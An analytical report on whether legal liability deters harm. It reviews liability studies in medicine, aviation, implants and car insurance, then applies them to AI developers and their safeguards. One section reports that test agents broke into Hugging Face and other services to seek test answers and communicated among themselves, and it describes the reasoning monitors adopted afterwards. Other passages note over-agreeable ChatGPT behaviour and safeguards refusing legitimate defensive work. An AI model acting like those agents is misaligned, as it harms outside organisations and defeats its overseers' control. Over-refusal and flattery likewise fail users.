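American soldiers treated by military doctors at base hospitals cannot sue for malpractice. Family members treated there can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals under contract with the military. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these rules to estimate the effect of removing liability completely.

They also looked at patients who can sue in either kind of hospital, such as soldiers' families, to account for differences between base and civilian hospitals other than liability. If base hospitals spent 10% less than civilian hospitals on a soldier's wife but 15% less on the soldier, the extra five percentage points would probably reflect his inability to sue. As a second test, they used the closure of several base hospitals, which sent many soldiers to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

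NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) used data on nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. It used two methods, and both showed that hospitals provided about 5% less inpatient care to patients who could not sue. The difference was greatest in diagnosis, where those patients had 22% fewer tests. There was no evidence that they had more deaths, more readmissions or other worse outcomes. Much of the extra testing therefore seems to have protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients, which is known as defensive medicine.

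The researchers do not regard the evidence on patients' health as conclusive. Soldiers are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, which may change how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Those doctors also still had superiors and professional reputations to worry about. The study suggests that a supervised medical service can do without lawsuits for healthy patients, which is some way from showing that a company with no such supervision would be as careful without them. (Soldiers still cannot sue, but a 2019 law lets them seek compensation from a review board, as Task & Purpose reports.)

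### Caps on damages and mistakes in hospitals

Most malpractice research concerns a smaller change, the caps that many states place on jury awards for pain and suffering. Patients can still recover lost earnings and medical costs in full. If the threat of damages makes hospitals careful, these caps should lead to more mistakes.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, by Zabinski and Black, found that hospitals became less safe after states capped malpractice damages. The study compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in 26 states that did not. It used official indicators of injuries that hospitals can usually prevent. A working version of the paper, which Jotwell reviewed in 2015, reported that a broad range of these injuries gradually rose by 10% to 15% in the five states. Deaths did not noticeably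 increase, apparently because most of the additional mistakes were not serious enough to kill anyone.

The indicators come from hospital bills, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black also concede that something else may have changed in the five states. Their result is unusual, too. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally reduce the use of health care without worsening patients' outcomes. Besides Zabinski and Black's study, they cite one that found more deaths from treatment complications after caps and another that found fewer accidental deaths.

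The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. But the review acknowledges its main weakness, which is that many of the studies found no statistically clear effect. Such a result can mean that caps do no harm or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. Earlier studies also mostly counted deaths, often just after a cap took effect, so they could have missed a slow increase in less serious injuries. Caps probably have not caused a large increase in deaths, but they may have caused a moderate increase in less serious injuries.

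### Caesareans and the party who pays

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) examined birth records from 1989 to 2001 in US states whose tort laws changed during those years. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were followed by about 5% more caesareans and 6% more preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding. These results are evidence for almost the opposite of the common theory that the US caesarean rate is high because doctors fear being sued for doing too little.

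Their explanation is that a caesarean pays the doctor about twice as much as a normal birth and can take less time. Doctors therefore have an incentive to operate in borderline cases, but fear of a lawsuit over a botched operation holds them back. When a cap on damages reduces that fear, they operate more.

A second reform, to the rule of joint and several liability, had the opposite effect. Under that rule, a patient injured by several people can collect the whole award from any one of them. If a doctor and a nurse both made mistakes, the patient could collect everything from the nurse's employer, the hospital, which would then have to recover the doctor's share. Several states changed the rule so that only a defendant responsible for at least half the harm could owe the full amount. Caesareans then fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors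 and hospitals took more care once each was more likely to pay for its own mistakes.

Two details make this more convincing. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. Doctors also seem to have anticipated the court rulings, because caesareans were already falling in the year before courts struck down caps. Patients injured before such a ruling can benefit from it, so a doctor who expects one has reason to change at once.

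The results are less clear for the babies. Neither reform affected their scores on the standard test of health at birth. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no connection between bad outcomes at birth and either tort reforms or the price of malpractice insurance. They suspect that liability makes obstetricians take more precautions than are worthwhile. In the studies of obstetric procedures that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, ten results showed that reforms reduced the use of procedures such as caesareans, ten showed an increase and thirty showed no clear effect. The evidence on reforms to joint and several liability is more consistent. Six results showed better outcomes, three showed no effect and none showed worse outcomes.

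This matters for AI because several companies may share the blame when a model hurts someone. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, moving liability from one company to another changes nothing, since they can adjust their prices and contracts to compensate. Doctors and hospitals could in theory do the same. If Currie and MacLeod are right, they did not adjust enough, so it mattered whom the patient could sue.

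### How the same threat can cause waste and care

Doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because almost all have insurance and claims seldom exceed what it covers. Their premiums do not usually depend on their own past claims either. Yet they fear lawsuits, which take time, cause stress and harm their reputations. Insurers must report every malpractice payment to a national database that hospitals can search. About 31% of American doctors have been sued, though more than 70% of the lawsuits lead to no payment.

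Only about 2% of patients injured by a doctor's negligence sue. Doctors fear lawsuits but are unlikely to face one after a mistake, which helps explain how liability can lead to too many precautions of one kind and too few of another.

Suppose a scan costs $1,000, which the patient's health insurer pays. It has one chance in 100,000 of preventing a $1 million injury, so it is worth only $10. But it costs the doctor nothing, so even a slight fear of a lawsuit is enough to make her order it. Now suppose that rereading a patient's notes takes $30 of the doctor's own time and has one chance in 10,000 of preventing the same injury. Rereading them is worth $100, so she should do it. If a lawsuit would cost her $50,000 in time and reputation, and 2% of injured patients sue, rereading the notes reduces her expected loss from lawsuits by only ten cents. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives her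 almost no reason to reread them, though she may still do so because she cares about the patient.

An AI developer faces a similar choice. It can add disclaimers and refuse to answer medical questions at little expense to itself, because its users bear most of the loss, but delaying a launch by six weeks for more testing is expensive. A weak threat of liability may therefore lead to many refusals and little extra testing.

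A clear legal standard can help direct doctors towards useful precautions. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, studied hospital records from states that changed the legal standard of care. Treatment seemed to improve where the law began to expect better care, but it did not seem to get worse where the law lowered its standard or capped damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, care improved in areas where it had been poor and did not detectably change where it was already good. This is an encouraging sign that a clear standard could raise the worst AI developers to the level of the best, though courts could apply the new medical standards only because better hospitals already met them.

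### Small aircraft after 18 years

By the early 1990s, the American manufacturers Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. All three had been in business since about 1930, and people could sue them over almost any plane they had ever built. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. Lawsuits dropped sharply, and Cessna, Beech and a reorganised Piper went back to making small planes.

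Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, tracked accidents in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, allowing for the effects of age, model and year. Once a plane's manufacturer was no longer liable, the plane's chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from roughly 74 in 10,000 each year to 66. They got almost the same result when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law was passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no effect. A narrower comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, gave a similar estimate but was too imprecise to rule out chance. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the final estimate as 13.6%.

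Why would less liability mean fewer accidents? An aircraft's safety depends on its design and on how people use it. Before the law, an injured person could seek money from the manufacturer. Afterwards, owners and pilots bore more of the cost of accidents and seem to have become more careful. They retired old planes sooner, flew much less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. (The data on seat belts and flight plans come from planes that had accidents, so they are less reliable.)

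Helland and Tabarrok chose this case because the planes had left the factory at least 18 years earlier, so their makers could do little to change them. Their study therefore measures how users respond when design is fixed, and it does not show that manufacturers ignore liability. To learn how the law affected design, researchers would have to compare planes designed before and after 1994, and even that would probably reveal little. At 7% interest, a $100 loss 18 years from now is worth about $30 today, so removing such a distant threat should not change a design much.

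For AI, users' care matters most when a business gives an agent access to its own systems. If the business can recover all its losses from the developer, it has less reason to restrict what the agent can do. But a stranger whose computers the agent attacks had no part in deciding what the agent could access or do, and making strangers bear more of the loss would not make the business more careful.

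### Implants and the companies that supplied them

A different danger is that companies may respond to liability by leaving the market, as happened with medical implants. An artificial joint or heart valve needs only a small amount of plastic, so chemical companies such as DuPont earned very little from these sales. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants began to sue DuPont because the implants' maker, Vitek, had gone bankrupt. Women with silicone breast implants also sued the suppliers of the materials. Several large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

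Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared innovation in implants with innovation in other medical technology before and after this surge in liability. Innovation in implants fell substantially. The suppliers' patenting of plastics did not change significantly, presumably because implants were a small part of their business. The lawsuits therefore mostly harmed other companies and patients who might have benefited from a new implant.

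In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from most such lawsuits if they did not make or sell the implant and their materials met the agreed specifications. Patients can still sue the implant's maker. Courts treat suppliers of non-defective components similarly, and Ramakrishnan would extend that treatment to AI developers whose customers misuse a good model. But a frontier developer that sells access to its model keeps much more control over the final product than DuPont had over a jaw implant.

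The implant study measured inventions rather than injuries, so it doesn't show whether patients were better off overall. Some of the implants that were never invented might have been dangerous. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by Galasso and Luo, addresses that question more directly by studying lawsuits over medical devices. After a wave of lawsuits, companies introduced fewer new devices of the type involved, but not fewer of other types, and their patenting did not fall. The lawsuits also appeared to make companies develop safer devices.

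That study also found that the likelihood of lawsuits depended strongly on whether the public could see injury reports and whether federal law overrode state law. Both issues are unsettled for AI, since states have begun to require incident reports and Congress is considering overriding some state laws.

### No-fault insurance and road deaths

After a car accident, the injured person normally has to show that the other driver was careless. From the 1970s, many American states replaced part of this system with no-fault insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries no matter who caused them. In return, drivers give up the right to sue over less serious injuries. If lawsuits make people drive carefully, road deaths should rise under no-fault.

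Comparing states is a difficult way to test this. A state may adopt no-fault because its roads are dangerous and its insurance is expensive, and no-fault could then appear to have caused those problems. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) tried to allow for this in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, a study of road deaths in every state from 1968 to 1994. A version with data from 1982 to 1994, *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, concludes that no-fault states had significantly higher rates of fatal accidents.

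*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used data from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%. It also found that being insured made drivers less careful, an example of the moral hazard described earlier.

Other researchers disagree. Knowledge at Wharton notes that some earlier studies found more deaths and others found no effect, and that many did not fully account for other causes of accidents. Jotwell's reviewer considered the question open even after the newer studies. Some research on New Zealand and Quebec, which completely abolished lawsuits over road injuries, found a marked increase in deaths, but studies of American states that used more sophisticated statistics found none.

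There is also reason to doubt that the effect is large, because no-fault laws mainly restrict lawsuits over minor injuries, whereas these studies count deaths, for which families can usually still sue. Restricting minor-injury lawsuits could still affect deaths, since the same careless driving may cause both. But careless drivers already risk their own lives, criminal charges and higher premiums, so reducing the threat of a lawsuit may not change their driving much.

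### Which of these industries does AI resemble?

The table compares the four industries with three kinds of harm from AI on five conditions that help liability to work. (Frequent claims help because companies can learn from them.)

| Source of harm | Can defendants pay? | Can victims trace the cause? | Are claims frequent? | Is the standard clear? | Can victims sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | Usually, through insurance | Often difficult, since patients were already ill | Yes, though few injured patients claim | Fairly, from professional practice | Yes, often with a cap |
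| Small aircraft | Usually, but Piper went bankrupt | Usually, because officials investigate crashes | Yes | Fairly, for design and maintenance | Not the maker of an old plane |
| Implants | Large suppliers could, but Vitek could not | The implant is known, but its effects may be disputed | They come in waves | Partly | Yes, with exceptions for suppliers |
| Driving | Up to the limits of their insurance | Usually | Very | Yes, from traffic law | Not for minor injuries under no-fault |
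| Chatbot injuries | Large developers can, for individual injuries | Logs show the conversation, but not always its effect | Increasingly | Not yet | Yes, for physical injury |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | For smaller attacks | Only with good records | Not yet | Not yet | Often not, for purely financial loss |
| Rare catastrophes | No | Perhaps not | No | No | Perhaps not, if courts stop working |

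The table cannot show which conditions matter most, because the industries differ in many other ways. A few of the studies isolate one condition, but no study has varied all five. Frakes and Jena looked at standards, and the Texas oil producers described earlier became cleaner when the state made sure they could pay.

Chatbot injuries look most like medical malpractice. The injured person or the family usually knows which product was involved, and a record of the conversation often survives. A large developer can pay damages for a death or a serious injury. As in medicine, it may be hard to tell what the defendant caused and what would have happened anyway, particularly when a user was already suicidal. The main difference is that a jury can judge doctors against established medical practices. If chatbots follow medicine's pattern, liability may modestly reduce injuries and lead to a lot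 of unhelpful caution.

Cyberattacks by agents meet fewer of the conditions, especially if the attacker downloaded the model's weights. Drivers, by contrast, know the rules, know that the other driver in an accident can usually identify them, and hear about other people's accidents all the time.

We can't learn much about rare catastrophes from any of the four industries. These studies detect changes of 5% or 15% in accidents that happen thousands of times a year, and their methods wouldn't work for a disaster that might happen once. A company that expects such a disaster to bankrupt it also has different incentives from an insured surgeon. A small improvement in ordinary safety would not show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen, especially if preventing catastrophes takes different precautions.

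### Adding liability to a new industry

Almost all this research concerns small changes to a long-established liability system. A cap on damages for pain and suffering leaves other damages unlimited. In Currie and MacLeod's data, the average cap was about $474,000, and they estimated that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have almost no effect on caesareans. So a study that finds caps did no harm shows only that the last part of a large award adds little deterrence, and hospitals might still be less safe if nobody had ever been able to sue them.

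Even the doctors whom soldiers could not sue worked in a profession that had faced lawsuits for generations. Hospitals may have adopted many of their routines partly because of past lawsuits, and they do not abandon those routines when the law changes. Zabinski and Black's finding that safety declined slowly fits this explanation but does not prove it.

AI developers have far fewer established routines than hospitals do. The first large verdicts could therefore affect them more than another verdict affects a hospital, because every developer would learn which tests a jury expects. Those verdicts could also do more harm, because a developer that cannot predict what courts will demand may avoid whole areas of business.

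Of these cases, the surge in suppliers' liability for implants most closely resembles the sudden arrival of liability in a new field. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers with almost no financial loss. A frontier developer cannot give up AI so easily, but it can stop offering medical advice, refuse teenage customers or sell only to businesses. Whether these restrictions would make people safer depends on what they would use instead.

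## Have AI developers changed their behaviour under legal pressure?

Since 2024, AI developers have faced official investigations, new state laws and lawsuits over injuries. Over the same period they have added many safeguards, mostly for teenagers and people in distress. Launches postponed for fear of a lawsuit are much harder to find.

### Safeguards for teenagers and people in distress

The table lists the main changes at OpenAI and Character.AI, the reasons the companies gave, and the other pressures on them at the time.

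| Date | Change | Company's stated reason | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions | To help users control their time | A judge had let the *Garcia* suit against Character.AI continue in May |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls for ChatGPT | To help families guide teenagers' use | The *Raine* suit, a federal inquiry and a warning from 44 state attorneys general |
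| 27 October 2025 | ChatGPT's default model responds better to distress | To guide people towards real-world support | The same |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | News reports and regulators' questions | Several suits, the federal inquiry and a new Senate bill |
| 20 January 2026 | ChatGPT estimates which users are under 18 | To protect teenagers and "treat adults like adults" | Seven suits in 2025, and plans to allow adult content |
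| 7 May 2026 | Adults can name a contact whom OpenAI may alert | To connect people with someone they trust | The coordinated suits in California |

Character.AI's first restrictions coincided with its first big lawsuit, *Garcia*. On the day the suit began in October 2024, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It presumably prepared them beforehand, since such changes take more than a day.

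A year later, Character.AI went much further. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced an end to open-ended chat for users under 18 from 25 November, limited them to two hours a day until then, and promised to check ages. About 10% of its 20 million users would leave, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Of all the changes in the table, this is the clearest case of a company losing business.

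In its statement, the company cited press reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It did not cite the lawsuits. Journalists had recently found a chatbot on the site, modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The FTC (2025), the federal consumer-protection agency, had ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, before and after deployment. Character.AI's chief executive said the company would eventually have made the change anyway, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). If he is right, the pressure only made the change happen sooner, which still matters for the children who would have used the service in the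 meantime.

The ban also restricted the company's customers instead of making its product safer for them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but said it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on the characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about whether the company could identify minors reliably.

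### What OpenAI had begun before *Raine*

OpenAI started some of its changes before the Raines sued. Three weeks before the suit, it admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It said it was developing tools to detect distress, and that more than 90 doctors had helped it create ways to score long conversations.

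On 26 August, the day the suit was filed, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It said it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more right away. It acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and promised parental controls. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said OpenAI had begun building features for families "earlier this year".

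The suit therefore probably hastened the announcement and may have hastened the work, some of which OpenAI was already doing. Legal pressure could still have prompted that earlier work, since *Garcia* had been in court since 2024 and OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to read the May 2025 ruling.

We can also look for the suit's influence by comparing what the Raines asked for with what OpenAI did. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they wanted mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI did introduce parental controls, after consulting the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to *Introducing parental controls* (2025). But the controls work only if the parent and teenager link their accounts. The teenager can undo the link, although OpenAI then tells the parent.

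OpenAI chose to estimate users' ages rather than verify them. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that guesses age from signals such as the hours when someone is active. An adult mistaken for a minor can send a selfie to prove their age. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) points out that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT, so the system also had a commercial use. On the third demand, OpenAI's September plan was to pass conversations that showed acute distress to a slower, more careful model rather than end them.

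The change most relevant to testing appears in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), which reports new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. A plaintiff in *Raine* could point to these as the tests that GPT-4o lacked. The same post says OpenAI will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". That statement is weak evidence of the company's motives either way, since admitting that a suit had prompted a safeguard might suggest that the safeguard was overdue.

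Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the changes work. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, but OpenAI set those standards and measured the results itself. Some ideas were also slow to reach users. OpenAI first mentioned alerts to a trusted contact on the day of the *Raine* suit and launched them more than eight months later, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

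### The break-in at Hugging Face

The threat of liability did less to prevent the 2026 incidents in which models under test got into other organisations' systems. The best documented is the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI had. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability but decided that the test did not need to stop. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed such tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

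Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal data and credentials, that it didn't know which model was responsible, and that it had told the police. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public the next day. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. By then, executives at other AI companies were demanding a fuller explanation, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation.

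After the breach, other developers looked for similar cases. Anthropic found three in its own tests and later reported a fourth. Meta also said one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. People outside these companies might never have learned of the cases if Hugging Face hadn't detected the breach.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. He didn't sue, and OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI's account of 26 August mentions no payment. That week Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The eight states that sued in October cited the break-in.

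According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company locked away the model mainly responsible for the incident, paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

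OpenAI also concluded that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The July version might have caught less, however, because OpenAI had improved its monitors by August. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs in this way, but not these tests. In a negligence case, that would be strong evidence that the precaution was available and affordable. Delangue told Fortune that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101".

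OpenAI published a good deal that a plaintiff could use, although Ramakrishnan's argument would predict that fear of legal records would keep it from investigating. But its report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing separately how its staff had handled the warnings. OpenAI also hired some of its outside experts to assist its lawyers, which can help a company keep parts of an investigation confidential. A former employee told Forlini (2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*) that friends still at the company had gone quiet about the incident.

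The dates suggest that the breach itself prompted the new safeguards. OpenAI had shut down the test and stopped training the model by 25 July, a month before Alabama's subpoena and well before any state sued over the incident. But lawyers were involved from early on, and a human who did what the agents did could face criminal charges. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it needed investors' trust. The investigation alone used computing that experts valued at $4 million to $15 million.

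### Launch dates, insurance and warnings to investors

OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. This is the clearest recent case of a frontier developer postponing a release over safety, and it followed a publicly known accident. OpenAI gave Astra's growing abilities as a second reason for stronger safeguards. In 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, but that was before the *Raine* suit and after the update had reached users.

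Neither case shows that a lawsuit made a developer test longer before a launch. Such cases may exist, but developers rarely publish how long they tested a model, and even more rarely say that a safety team asked for extra time and got it.

Securities filings show more about what companies fear. Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its models might advance too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that autonomous systems could cause large-scale harm without human involvement. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

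Anthropic warns that it could face large and unpredictable claims if an agent harms somebody while acting for a user, and it is unsure how far its contracts would protect it (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). It has promised to cover some other parties' losses without an upper limit, and disclosed that the FTC had demanded information from it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers are able to cover. The cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits was also rising, but that insurance protects managers, so the increase doesn't show that an insurer is inspecting the models.

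These warnings show that Anthropic's managers know the company could have to pay for harm, which deterrence depends on, but they don't show that it tests more as a result. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue over omissions, so a lawyer would list these dangers even if nothing else changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a more revealing warning that additional safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position, which may lead some shareholders to want less testing.

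### Why the cause is hard to identify

It is unclear whether OpenAI would have added parental controls to ChatGPT without the *Raine* lawsuit. As in the studies of other industries, finding out requires a comparison with a similar company that faced no such pressure, and there isn't one. Meta announced parental controls in the same autumn, but it was also part of the FTC's seven-company inquiry, and Reuters had published internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The 44 attorneys general addressed their warning to major AI companies generally, including Anthropic, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*.

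A suit against one company also shows the others that they could be sued. If *Garcia*, the suit against Character.AI, made OpenAI more careful too, comparing the two companies would make the suit's effect look smaller than it was, perhaps even zero.

The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to tell whether a rule has worked. Suppose a new rule applied to only one of six developers, and that one improved the most over the next year. Even if the rule had no effect and each developer was equally likely to improve the most, this would happen one time in six. Researchers usually want the chance of such a coincidence to be below one in twenty, which they cannot achieve by ranking six developers once.

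The harm that leads to a lawsuit can also lead a developer to add a safeguard without legal pressure. Employees who learn that a teenager died after using their product may want to fix it whether or not his parents sue. The death also brings press coverage and worries customers. Hugging Face, for example, changed a lot before any lawsuit.

Settlements add little information. In January 2026, soon after the ban on open-ended chat took effect, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia*, so other developers didn't learn which precautions would have satisfied a jury. A settlement can also include private promises to change a product, and outsiders may later mistake those changes for voluntary improvements.

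Finally, the public mostly sees the changes that companies choose to announce. A developer may never disclose that it abandoned a product on its lawyers' advice, even though liability would be most effective in such cases, and it won't disclose that it stopped recording bad test results. The public record could therefore understate the benefits or the harms of legal pressure.

### A study that could show an effect

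Comparing states with different liability laws can miss the effect of those laws, because companies often change a product everywhere at once. eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, lists Character.AI's ban among the rules for users there, although the best-known lawsuits were American. If a California law made a chatbot safer in every state, comparing California with Texas would show no difference.

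Comparing products would be better. Suppose a new law makes companies liable for injuries from companion chatbots but not from homework chatbots. Before legislators propose it, researchers write a set of long test conversations, including some in which a user mentions suicide, and run them every month on both kinds of product. They keep the scripts secret, and independent doctors score the replies without knowing which product they came from.

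If harmful replies then fell from 8% to 4% for companion chatbots but only from 8% to 6% for homework chatbots, the researchers would attribute the extra two-percentage-point drop to the law. With 5,000 independent conversations for each group in each period, they could usually distinguish that effect from random variation in the replies.

Researchers could measure each product better with more conversations, but that would not make up for having too few companies. Companion chatbots are a good subject because many firms sell them, including small ones. Researchers could also check whether the two groups were improving at the same rate before the law. If a company used the same model for both kinds of product, one repair could improve both and the comparison would miss part of the benefit, so the study should include firms that sell only one kind. It should also start early, because companies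 may act before a law takes effect, as the doctors Currie and MacLeod studied did before court rulings.

The tests should also count refusals of legitimate requests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a freely available model instead. A law that halved harmful replies but doubled such refusals might not be an improvement.

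On the day the Raines sued, the Associated Press (2025) reported a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide. All three generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. The study provides a partial baseline. Repeating its questions would show whether ChatGPT, the main target of the later suits, has improved more than the other two, although a comparison of only three products would be suggestive at best.

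None of this would show whether frontier developers delay risky launches, because a test of a finished chatbot can't show when its maker was ready to release it. Researchers would need confidential records of each release showing when training finished, which tests the company ran, whether anyone asked for more time, and who decided to go ahead. They could then check whether requests for more time succeed more often after a liability rule takes effect, including for models that never caused harm. The FTC's 2025 orders asked seven companies about their testing before and after deployment, so the agency may already have some of the data on chatbots from before such a rule.
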